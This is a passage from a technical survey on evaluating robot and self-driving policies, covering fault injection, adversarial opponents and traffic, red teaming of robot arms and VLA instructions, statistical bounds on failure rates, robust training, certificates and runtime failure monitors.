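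The comparison somewhat favours DriveFI, because the random tests partly used milder faults on a different system. In 2,400 of them, the fault was a flipped bit in the graphics processor running DriveAV, and only 1.9% of those flips silently changed the car's commands. DriveFI chose from 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios, of which at least 460, or about one in 640, are hazardous. A random sample of 5,000 of these should therefore have included about eight hazardous faults. If one in 640 is close to the true rate, DriveFI's selections were still about 500 times as likely to be hazardous as random faults of the same kind.

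The paper also reports a 3,690-fold speedup, comparing the four hours spent selecting faults with 615 days to simulate every fault. This leaves out the 54 hours that Jha and colleagues spent simulating the selected faults. Including those hours reduces the speedup to about 250-fold, or 760-fold if the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios, as a footnote implies.

DriveFI covers faults that last for a single moment. Longer faults can be dangerous even when they are less carefully timed. In one run, Apollo became unsafe after the throttle command stayed at its maximum for 30 frames. Using DriveFI also requires knowing how the system's modules connect, so it would be harder to apply to an end-to-end network.

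### Hostile opponents and traffic

Another way to find failures is to add a second machine or vehicle that behaves awkwardly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) studies this in simulated contests between two robots, including a football penalty shoot-out and a fight on a round platform. The researchers took policies already trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against earlier versions of their opponents, kept those policies fixed, and searched for new opponents that would beat them.

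In a contest between robots, the opponent cannot alter its victim's sensors, but the victim observes the positions of the opponent's joints. The opponent can therefore move in ways that give the victim observations that never came up in training. Unlike with an adversarial patch, every observation is accurate. Contests suit a search for such movements because the opponent is supposed to make the victim lose. Real drivers rarely want a crash, so when testing a driving policy, the tester has to limit how hostile the other drivers may be.

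Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, introduced a closed-loop platform that tests end-to-end driving models with hostile traffic. It replays recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and an image generator turns the positions of the road and vehicles into realistic camera images. Each test has two runs. In the first, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the platform records the path of the car under test. For the second, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle, and the platform chooses the path with the highest score:

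score = p × cʷ × e^(−vJ)

Here p is the probability that the prediction model assigns to the path, and J measures how jerky the motion is. The collision term c equals 1 if the path would hit the car at the first time step and shrinks towards 0 for later collisions. The weight w sets the importance of the collision, and v sets the importance of smooth motion.

The likelihood term affects how paths rank but doesn't exclude unlikely ones. For example, if c shrinks by 10% per step and both weights are 1, a path that hits the car immediately and has a probability of 1% scores higher than an equally smooth path that hits it 30 steps later and has a probability of 20%.

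Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models trained on real driving data, on 500 recorded segments. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The driving score combines safety, comfort and progress.

| Model | Traffic | No-collision score | Segments completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Recorded | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.683 |
| UniAD | Hostile | 0.550 | 0.398 | 0.356 |
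| VAD | Recorded | 0.854 | 0.806 | 0.615 |
| VAD | Hostile | 0.574 | 0.408 | 0.340 |

Hostile traffic roughly halved both the driving score and the share of segments completed. Geng and colleagues conclude from an example that the traffic, not the generated images, caused the failures. But UniAD's 3D object detection accuracy was 18.46 on the generated images and 37.93 on real ones. The models coped with the generated images in recorded traffic, so poor images alone cannot explain the drop. The images could still have made a sudden cut-in harder to detect in time.

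The models also received new images only twice a second, which left little time to react. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 m between images. Geng and colleagues did not check whether a better driver could have avoided the collisions, so the scores measure how much the hostile traffic disrupted the models but not how many crashes were the models' fault.

### Predicting failures of robot arms

Failures that depend on what a camera sees are harder to search for, because building a simulator with realistic images of a new workplace can take months. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues instead predict a robot arm's failures from edited photographs. (Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail.) Their method, RoboART, uses an image editor to change one thing, such as the colour of the table, in camera images from the start of normal runs. A vision-language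 model discards edits that don't match the request.

RoboART then passes each edited image through the policy and marks it as an anomaly if the resulting internal features are too far from those of the closest training images. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies. Majumdar and colleagues set the distance threshold so that the prediction for ordinary images matches the policy's known success rate. For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold marks about 35% of ordinary images as anomalies. If 90 of 100 edited images exceed the same threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

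More than 500 trials on a real Kuka arm tested RoboART's predictions for two policies under twelve changes to lighting, background, nearby objects and table height. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, and the rank correlations between predicted and actual success were 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would do more harm than having a person stand close by. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

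Each real success rate was measured over about 20 trials, so even perfect predictions would differ from the measured rates by up to about 9 points on average. An error of 10 points is close to that limit. An error of 19 points is about twice as large, although Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly within the noise.

Better image editing might not help much. The anomaly detector's errors were 20 and 21 points on real photographs of the changed scenes, though this test used only about a fifth as many images. Some of the error probably arises because the policy does not always fail when an image is unfamiliar. RoboART also cannot detect changes that don't show in the first image, such as a heavier object, and people still have to choose which changes to test.

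Majumdar and colleagues used the predictions to decide what data to collect. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance and trained the policy further. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other lighting and backgrounds for which they had collected no new data.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2026) searches a wider range of changes, including the colours and shapes of objects. The method first runs the arm's policy under some known changes and records whether each run succeeds. It then uses images and short descriptions of these runs to train a network that represents each run as 512 numbers, placing runs with the same outcome close together. A reinforcement learning agent searches this space for failures. It receives a reward when the nearest recorded run failed and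 a penalty for repeating itself. Its rewards shrink as it moves away from the recorded runs.

The search needs no more robot trials because it copies each outcome from the nearest recorded run. For the same reason, it would probably miss a failure unlike anything in the recordings.

Sagar and colleagues tested the agent on pairs of simulated conditions, one that led to success and one that led to failure. It identified the riskier condition in 80.7% of pairs on average, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o with five examples and 50% for random guessing. On 21 changes absent from the training data, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks.

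In a much smaller test on a real UR5e arm, RoboMD correctly ranked four objects by how likely the arm was to fail with them, including one object it had not seen before. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, so the result is encouraging but is weak evidence of accuracy in general. In simulation, further training on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised one policy's accuracy from 67.91% to 92.83%. Training on all known failures raised it to only 85.48% and used about seven times as much data.

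Researchers can also search for instructions that a policy should be able to follow but doesn't. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), Karnik, Hong and colleagues give GPT-4o an image of the scene and a brief description of the task, and ask it for difficult ways to phrase the instruction. They run the policy on each phrasing and include those it fails on as examples in the next request. One model that could follow "open the drawer" failed when told to grip the handle gently and pull.

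Instructions found by automated search lowered the success rate of 3D-Diffuser, a policy with about 200 million parameters, from 90% to 53% on CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks. Simply rewording the original instructions lowered it only to 66.9%. Many instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail also made another model, GR-1, fail, so the weaknesses were not all specific to one network.

On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, 3D-Diffuser's success rate fell from 79% to 3% before the search had used any feedback from failed attempts. Karnik and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned RLBench's fixed sentence templates and could not follow ordinary phrasing. The arm can physically do these tasks, so the failures are avoidable as long as each new instruction still describes the same task. The method relies on GPT-4o to ensure this. According to Majumdar and colleagues, all of the evaluations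 were run in simulation, so they do not show whether the same failures occur on a physical robot.

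## Estimating how often a policy fails

An automated search proves that a failure exists by producing one example, but the example doesn't show how often the failure would occur in normal use. If c stands for the conditions a policy meets, such as clear weather or another car cutting in, its failure rate is

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c), summed over all conditions c.

An attack experiment measures P(failure | c) for only one condition c. If a patch makes a robot arm fail in every episode, P(failure | patch) is 1. If one run in 100,000 has such a patch in view, the patch adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the failure rate. If someone glues the patch to the table, the arm fails in every run. P(patch) depends on what attackers decide to do, so laboratory trials cannot estimate it.

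Searches for faults have the same limitation. DriveFI's 82% hazard rate covers only faults chosen because they looked dangerous, and turning it into an accident rate would require knowing how often each fault occurs on the road.

### Confidence bounds

Suppose a policy fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining p satisfies

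(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 500 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. A robot with that failure rate would still fail about six times a day if it did the task 1,000 times a day.

When some trials fail, testers usually report an interval for the success rate. For an observed success rate s in n trials, one common version, the Wilson interval, is

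[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 190 successes in 200 trials, s is 0.95 and the interval runs from about 91% to 97%.

This interval is too wide to rank models that score a point apart. A second model with 192 successes would have an interval from about 92% to 98%, which overlaps almost completely with the first model's. Even if both models had a true success rate of exactly 95%, their scores would differ by a point or more in almost three quarters of such comparisons.

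*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. With that many trials, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. By the same calculation, distinguishing 95% from 96% takes about 6,700 trials per policy.

### Trials that share tasks

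These calculations overstate the evidence when trials resemble each other. A standard LIBERO test of 500 episodes consists of ten tasks, each run from 50 fixed starting positions. A policy that cannot open a certain drawer will probably fail from most of that task's starting positions, so those failures together provide little more evidence than one failure would.

In an extreme case, a policy always succeeds at nine of the ten tasks and always fails at the other. It succeeds in 450 of 500 trials, and the Wilson interval for independent trials is 87% to 92%. But as evidence of how the policy would do on other household tasks, this result is closer to nine successes in ten trials, which gives an interval of 60% to 98%. The narrow interval is reasonable only for estimating performance on those ten tasks.

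Most cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same task and m is the number of trials per task, then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the 500 episodes are worth about 85.

In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues resampled whole tasks to check how much the model rankings depended on the choice of tasks. Such resampling typically draws ten tasks at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and ranks the models again. π0.5 came first in all four task groups, and in three of them it stayed first in nearly every resample. In the fourth, LIBERO-10, it stayed first in only 65% of resamples, and five other models were statistically indistinguishable from it.

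Trials on a physical robot can also be statistically dependent, for example because they share a setup or operator. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, give the example of a test that runs through sunset, so later trials have different lighting. They warn against running trials until enough succeed, and recommend setting the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run.

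### How many miles would show that a car is safe

The bound for clean trials has its best-known application in driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, treat each mile as a trial. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

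Other questions take even longer to answer. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of evidence, each at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
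| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required mileage grows quickly as the difference to be shown shrinks, and showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the cars' death rate before the public starts using them. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks, but a company that puts that many cars on the road has in effect already released them.

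The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive. Miles on dry, familiar streets provide little evidence about driving in snow. The human benchmark must also be comparable, but it includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. It also changes over time, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

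Above all, the software must stay the same. An update can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the mileage count restarts at zero with each version. That is often too harsh, because most of the system may be unchanged. But counting the old miles toward the new version requires an argument, based on something other than the mileage, about what the update could have affected.

The formula also leaves out everything the engineers knew before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the System Safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier confidence. Its writer also co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock.

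Suppose a car's true death rate is either 0.5 or 5 per 100 million miles. The chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is 61% at the lower rate and 0.7% at the higher one. After such a run, an engineer who was 90% sure of the lower rate should be 99.9% sure, and one who was 10% sure should be 91% sure. This example makes the lower rate look easier to establish than it is, because it excludes rates in between, such as 1.5, which are much harder to rule out. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The post also mentions later work by the same group that extends the reasoning to changes in the car or its use.

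### Testing rare cases more often

Most miles provide almost no information about crashes because nothing dangerous happens. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If situation x has probability P(x) in the world and q(x) in the test, each crash counts with the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes divided by the number of test runs.

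Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, that the car under test crashes in 2% of these cases, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002, or one in 500,000 trips. Ordinary testing would need 500,000 trips on average to see one crash. A tester instead runs 1,000 simulated trips, half of them with a sharp cut-in. About ten of those 500 trips end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.000002, which matches the true rate.

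The correction is accurate only if P(x) is. If sharp cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. More test runs would narrow the interval around the wrong number without revealing the error. A danger missing from P(x), such as fog, adds nothing to the estimate, however often it causes crashes.

A poor choice of q can also make the estimate wrong, even when P is right. Suppose the car also crashes on one in a million ordinary trips. These crashes raise the true crash rate by half, but a test with 500 ordinary trips would almost certainly contain none of them. If a test did contain one, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to roughly 0.002, which is hundreds of times too high. The estimates from many such tests would average to the correct rate, but any single estimate would probably be wrong.

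### Dense reinforcement learning

Real traffic has far more variables than this example, so choosing a good q by hand is difficult. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to choose it. In the simulator, the surrounding cars normally drive like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network raises the probability that one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The simulator has both the normal and the altered probability of every move, so it can divide the first by the second for each move and multiply the results to get the weight for the whole run.

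Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The "dense" version discards moments with no danger of a crash soon, joins up the remaining ones, and trains only on those. In a preliminary task where the network had to cause as many crashes as possible, this filtering removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the steps made no progress. For the main task, the reward penalises crashes with large weights, because a few such crashes can make the estimate unreliable.

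On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic and in about 0.000016% with normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with normal traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

The trained traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per run, but the saving in runs was smaller because each weighted crash is less informative. The estimate needs more crashes when their weights differ widely. With normal traffic, 190 million runs produce about 30 crashes, whereas 91,000 runs with trained traffic produce about 290. The saving fell to about 940-fold for 25-kilometre trips.

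Feng and colleagues then drove a real Lincoln car, running Autoware, on two test tracks among virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million runs in normal traffic. The claim that the method can be 100,000 times faster comes from these figures. In simulation, they had checked the weighted results against more than 200 million runs in normal traffic. Nobody could do that with a real car, so the track results depend more on the method being right.

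They call the estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the crash rates in the simulator's normal traffic. If that traffic differs from real traffic, the estimates reflect that difference. The study mainly varies the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so its crash rates don't account for bad weather or most of the sensor faults and attacks described earlier.

Some later hostile-traffic tests cannot produce a crash rate. The platform by Geng and colleagues always gives the other vehicle the highest-scoring path. The remaining paths never occur in the hostile runs, so no weighting of those runs can recover how often the tested car would crash in ordinary traffic.

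### Comparing robot policies with few trials

Robot researchers, unlike carmakers, often see failures, but a person has to reset the scene after every trial, so a typical comparison uses only 10 to 60 trials per policy.

Vincent and colleagues compute a lower bound on a policy's success rate from a small number of trials. They tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, running 50 trials with another red object on the table and 50 with only objects of other colours. It succeeded 4 times with the other red object and 38 times without it. At 95% confidence, the true success rate was at least 3.5% with the object and 64.1% without it. A user who needs a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy when no other red object is present, but only for the range of conditions that the trials sampled.

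Their bound is slightly tighter than the standard one because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, but two testers with identical results will get slightly different bounds. To check the method, they computed 100 bounds from 40 simulated trials each on five tasks. The bounds held 90% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

They also compared two published policies, RT-2 and VC-1, by calculating a lower bound on RT-2's performance and an upper bound on VC-1's. Each bound has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three settings, so RT-2 was better in each. This approach also shows how good each policy is, but it can miss differences that a direct comparison would detect.

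A direct comparison of two policies normally requires fixing the number of trials in advance. If testers check the results after 20 trials and run 20 more when the difference isn't yet significant, the extra check increases the chance of a false winner. With five equally spaced checks, a test with a nominal 5% error rate produces a significant difference between two equally good policies about 14% of the time.

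*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring a winner, and STEP spreads that risk evenly over the trials. With at most 50 trials per policy and a 5% risk, each trial can account for 0.1 percentage points of that risk. Before testing begins, STEP calculates which combinations of successes would be strong enough evidence to stop after each trial.

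In a towel-folding test on a real robot, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. With STEP, 19 to 23 trials of each would have been enough to identify the better one, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In another test, OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76% of 100 trials and another VLA, Octo, in 68%, which was too small a difference for STEP to show which was better. If those were the true success rates, a confident answer would require about 500 trials per policy. STEP needed at most 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, so an eight-point difference still takes many trials to confirm.

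Part of the difficulty is that a pass-or-fail score discards information. A robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both count as failures. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), the N-SCORE test instead compares scores between 0 and 1 that give credit for partial progress. It works like a series of bets that the new policy will score higher than the old one. The stake starts at 1, and after each pair of trials N-SCORE multiplies it by

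1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore stop as soon as it does and claim an improvement with 95% confidence. If the new policy always scored 0.8 and the old one 0.4, with ξ = 0.5, the stake would grow by 20% per pair and pass 20 after 17 pairs.

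On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that measure only success. But it compares policies by average progress, so a policy could rank higher by getting further in its failed attempts without completing the task more often. A buyer who only values finished tasks would still need the success rate.

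Comparing many policies increases the risk of error again. Six policies form 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false winners on average. *AnyRank* (2026) limits the chance of any error in the ranking and assigns more trials to the policies that are hardest to separate. It can use simulator results to decide which policies to run on the real robot first. A poor simulator may waste some real trials but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because only real trials count as evidence for the ranking.

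## Robust training, fault detection and fallback

Developers can make failures rarer by changing how they train a policy. They can also limit the harm from the remaining failures by monitoring the policy while it runs and having a simpler system ready to take over.

### Varied data and worst-case training

The simplest defence is to train on more varied data. Developers can record demonstrations with the camera in several places, or alter the images they already have. In a simulator, they can randomise the lighting, friction, camera position and motor strength for every episode, a method called domain randomisation. A policy trained with many camera positions can't rely on a fixed link between a place in the image and a hand movement.

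Randomisation lowers the average error, on which a rare but harmful condition has little effect. Random pixel noise also almost never resembles the noise an attacker would choose. Adversarial training therefore uses the worst permitted change instead of a random one. For a policy with parameters θ, a demonstrated action a* and a budget ε for the change δ, it tries to

minimise over θ the average of [max L(π_θ(o + δ), a*) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε]

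where L is the error and the average covers all demonstrations. To solve this min-max problem, the computer attacks the current network to find a harmful δ for each batch of demonstrations, then adjusts θ to reduce the error on the attacked inputs. With ten attack steps per batch, training costs roughly eleven times as much.

For the steering policy used earlier to explain attacks, a = 4o₁ − 6o₂, the worst change within a budget of 0.02 moves the angle by 0.02 × (4 + 6) = 0.2 degrees. If L is the absolute error, the inner maximum is the ordinary error plus 0.2. Training therefore favours smaller weights when they fit the demonstrations nearly as well. Smaller weights make the policy less sensitive to all its inputs, including useful ones, so adversarial training can reduce performance on clean data.

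In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied worst-case training to π0 and OpenVLA. They altered the demonstrated actions by the small error that the network fitted worst, then trained it on both the original and altered actions. They also changed the inputs, for example with camera errors or different lighting, and trained the network to output the same action. At each training step, an algorithm chose the kind of input change that had recently raised the error most, with a bonus for kinds it had seldom tried.

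Guo and colleagues raised average success across 17 perturbations of LIBERO tasks from 62.6% for ordinary π0 to 76.6%, while success without perturbations fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. When they instead trained π0 on randomly chosen input changes, it averaged 61.8% under the perturbations. Training on random changes raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 54.5%, but lowered success with ambiguous or distracting instructions from 79.2% to 56.7%.

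The full method raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points when the inputs were wrong, but by only 8.0 points when the arm's motion was wrong. Under external forces on the arm, which never appeared in training, success rose by just 3.7 points. This is weak evidence that the method protects against new kinds of disturbance.

On a real arm, with 25 demonstrations per task, every method succeeded in all unperturbed trials. In one task under four kinds of perturbation, the new policy succeeded 92.5% of the time and π0 37.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the gap narrowed to 95.0% versus 65.0%. None of the 17 perturbations was an adversarial patch, and the main results include no attack optimised against the finished network.

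### Protection against faults outside the training data

LIBERO-RIG shows that training on one set of perturbations can help very little with others. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, which has the same architecture but was trained further on the LIBERO-Plus perturbations, including moved cameras. Without faults, the two models have almost the same success rate (0.966 and 0.970). The table gives their success rates for each fault, averaged over five severities.

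| What changed | Does the fault itself change the image? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera's position | Yes | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| Fixed camera's orientation | Yes | 0.701 | 0.867 |
| Fixed camera's field of view | Yes | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Wrist camera's mount | Yes | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| Robot base's position | Yes | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Table height | Yes | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Size of gripper pads | Only in close-up | 0.872 | 0.874 |
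| Direction of commanded motion | No | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Strength of commands | No | 0.910 | 0.911 |
| Control rate | No | 0.661 | 0.653 |
| Noise in pose readings | No | 0.964 | 0.968 |

With a moved camera, OFT-Plus had a success rate of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for OpenVLA-OFT, but the two models stayed within 0.02 of each other for faults that leave the image unchanged. OFT-Plus also gained almost nothing for several faults that do change the image. It was trained with shifts of the fixed camera but not the wrist camera, and it did no better than OpenVLA-OFT when the wrist camera moved. A benchmark with only camera faults would have made OFT-Plus look robust in general. Developers who train on a list of perturbations therefore also need to test faults outside that list.

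Such training can also make a policy worse at other tasks. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The policy coped better with camera faults on two groups of short tasks, but its success on unperturbed LIBERO-10 tasks fell to 69%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of long tasks in the training mix. Adding more long tasks raised success to 85% but removed most of the camera gains, and neither fine-tuned version beat the original overall.

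Some faults are easier to fix outside the network. In the pilot tests, a 400-millisecond delay in commands cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left delays out of the benchmark's score because the software around a policy can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting new actions. This works in LIBERO because the objects stay still while the software waits.

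### Training against patches

In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed a defence specifically for adversarial patches. They found that a strong patch draws a VLA's attention away from the gripper and the target object while the model computes an action. To prevent this, they use the original network as a fixed teacher that receives clean images, and a copy as a student that receives disturbed ones. They retrain only the student's image-processing part, so that its features and attention match the teacher's. Another term in the training objective preserves the relations between features of the objects that matter for the instruction.

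On LIBERO, a patch covering 5% of the image made ordinary OpenVLA fail in every episode, but the retrained version failed in only 28.6%. Retraining barely changed the failure rate without a patch, which was 23.2% before and 23.5% after. An earlier defence that matched features but not attention still left a failure rate of 96.6% under the same kind of patch. Removing attention matching from the new defence raised the failure rate on the Spatial tasks from 17.0% to 87.5%.

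Zhang and colleagues also ran 100 trials per condition for each of three tasks on a real PiPER arm. A printed patch reduced the original policy's average success rate from 72% to 23%, while the retrained policy achieved 65% with the patch in view. They did not report real-arm results for the retrained policy without a patch, so it is unknown whether retraining reduces success under normal conditions there. They applied the defence only to OpenVLA.

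### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter a policy's decision, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone tried. Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof for any network. Suppose a driving policy must decide whether to brake. The car makes many copies of the camera image and adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. It then runs the network on each copy and takes the majority decision.

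Let p be the probability that a noisy copy leads to braking. An attacker changes the original image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If r is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the old and new images overlap so much that the probability of braking cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The majority still favours braking as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

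With colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, this limit is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if an attacker changed them all equally, the guarantee would cover a change of only 0.0006 to each. A patch that fills 5% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 alters the image by a distance of about 43, nearly 190 times the limit. Extending the guarantee to that patch would require a σ of about 19, which would add enough noise to make the image unrecognizable.

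Most physical changes are also far too large for the guarantee from smoothing over pixel values to cover. A small turn of the camera moves every edge in the image, and each pixel that goes from dark to light adds to the distance from the original image. Smoothing over camera angles instead could give a guarantee for turns, but not for dirt or glare.

The certificate also covers only one decision, and a drive contains thousands. For each one, the car has to estimate p by running the network on noisy copies of the input. As with clean trials of a robot, about 300 copies must all agree to show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99.

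Certificates for patches can instead assume a maximum patch area and allow any colours. In PatchGuard, cited by Zhang and colleagues, each image feature depends on only a small region, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. The method then masks suspicious features. The proof does not hold if the patch is larger than assumed.

### Detecting failures during a run

A runtime monitor computes a score from the robot's recent observations, actions or internal features, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures and gives earlier warnings, but also causes more false alarms. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, and detection time as the average time of the alarm in failed runs, excluding failures the monitor misses. A monitor that catches only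 the failures that are obvious early on can therefore have a short detection time despite missing the rest.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for VLAs that uses a small network to compute a failure score from features in the policy's last layer. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tested it on others. On the new simulated tasks, the better of its two versions gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. The monitor added less than a millisecond to each inference for π0 and π0-fast.

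The monitor sets its threshold by conformal prediction. In a simple version, a tester records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. The highest score from a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

This limits false alarms but not missed failures. The guarantee also fails if the new runs differ from the calibration runs, for example because someone has bumped the camera. The *SAFE* experiments calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to new ones, so the guarantee did not strictly hold. In two failures shown on a real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, when it could still bring help but could not prevent the drop.

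Collecting failed runs for training can be expensive or dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't need them. It measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data, and how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap, since a policy that keeps changing its plan is likely to fail. The monitor raises an alarm if either measure passes its threshold.

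The monitors' scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a real block task with π0.5, the chunk signal scored 0.95, the feature signal 0.73 and the combination 0.81. On a drawer task, the scores were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.68, in the same order. Combining the signals reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one, but can be worse than using the better one alone, probably because each adds its own false alarms. The chunk signal also requires overlapping chunks, which OpenVLA-OFT would not have had in LIBERO-RIG because it executed every chunk to the end.

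A monitor can also check an action before the robot carries it out. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, train a network to predict the features that would follow a proposed action and estimate the risk of failure from them.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm helps only if a useful response is still possible. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the simulator and policy states throughout each run, then restarted from those points with different responses. It counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of at least one response's success rate was 50% or higher.

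Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs on LIBERO-Plus, 14 had a saved point from which the policy could recover by continuing. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, put down anything it seemed to be holding and moved back before the policy resumed. In the other 32 runs, neither response worked well enough from any saved point. In some other settings, the script made recovery less likely.

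The study also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more time than it saves, if every alarm stops the run and resets the scene. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail, stopping each one early saves 10 seconds, and each false alarm adds 60 seconds for the reset and another attempt. The early stops save 100 seconds in total. About 1.7 false alarms among the 90 successful runs would cancel that saving, so the break-even false alarm rate is about 1.9%.

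Under the study's cost figures, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, added the equivalent of 0.08 resets to the cost of each completed task. In all 15 comparisons, using a monitor cost at least as much as never intervening.

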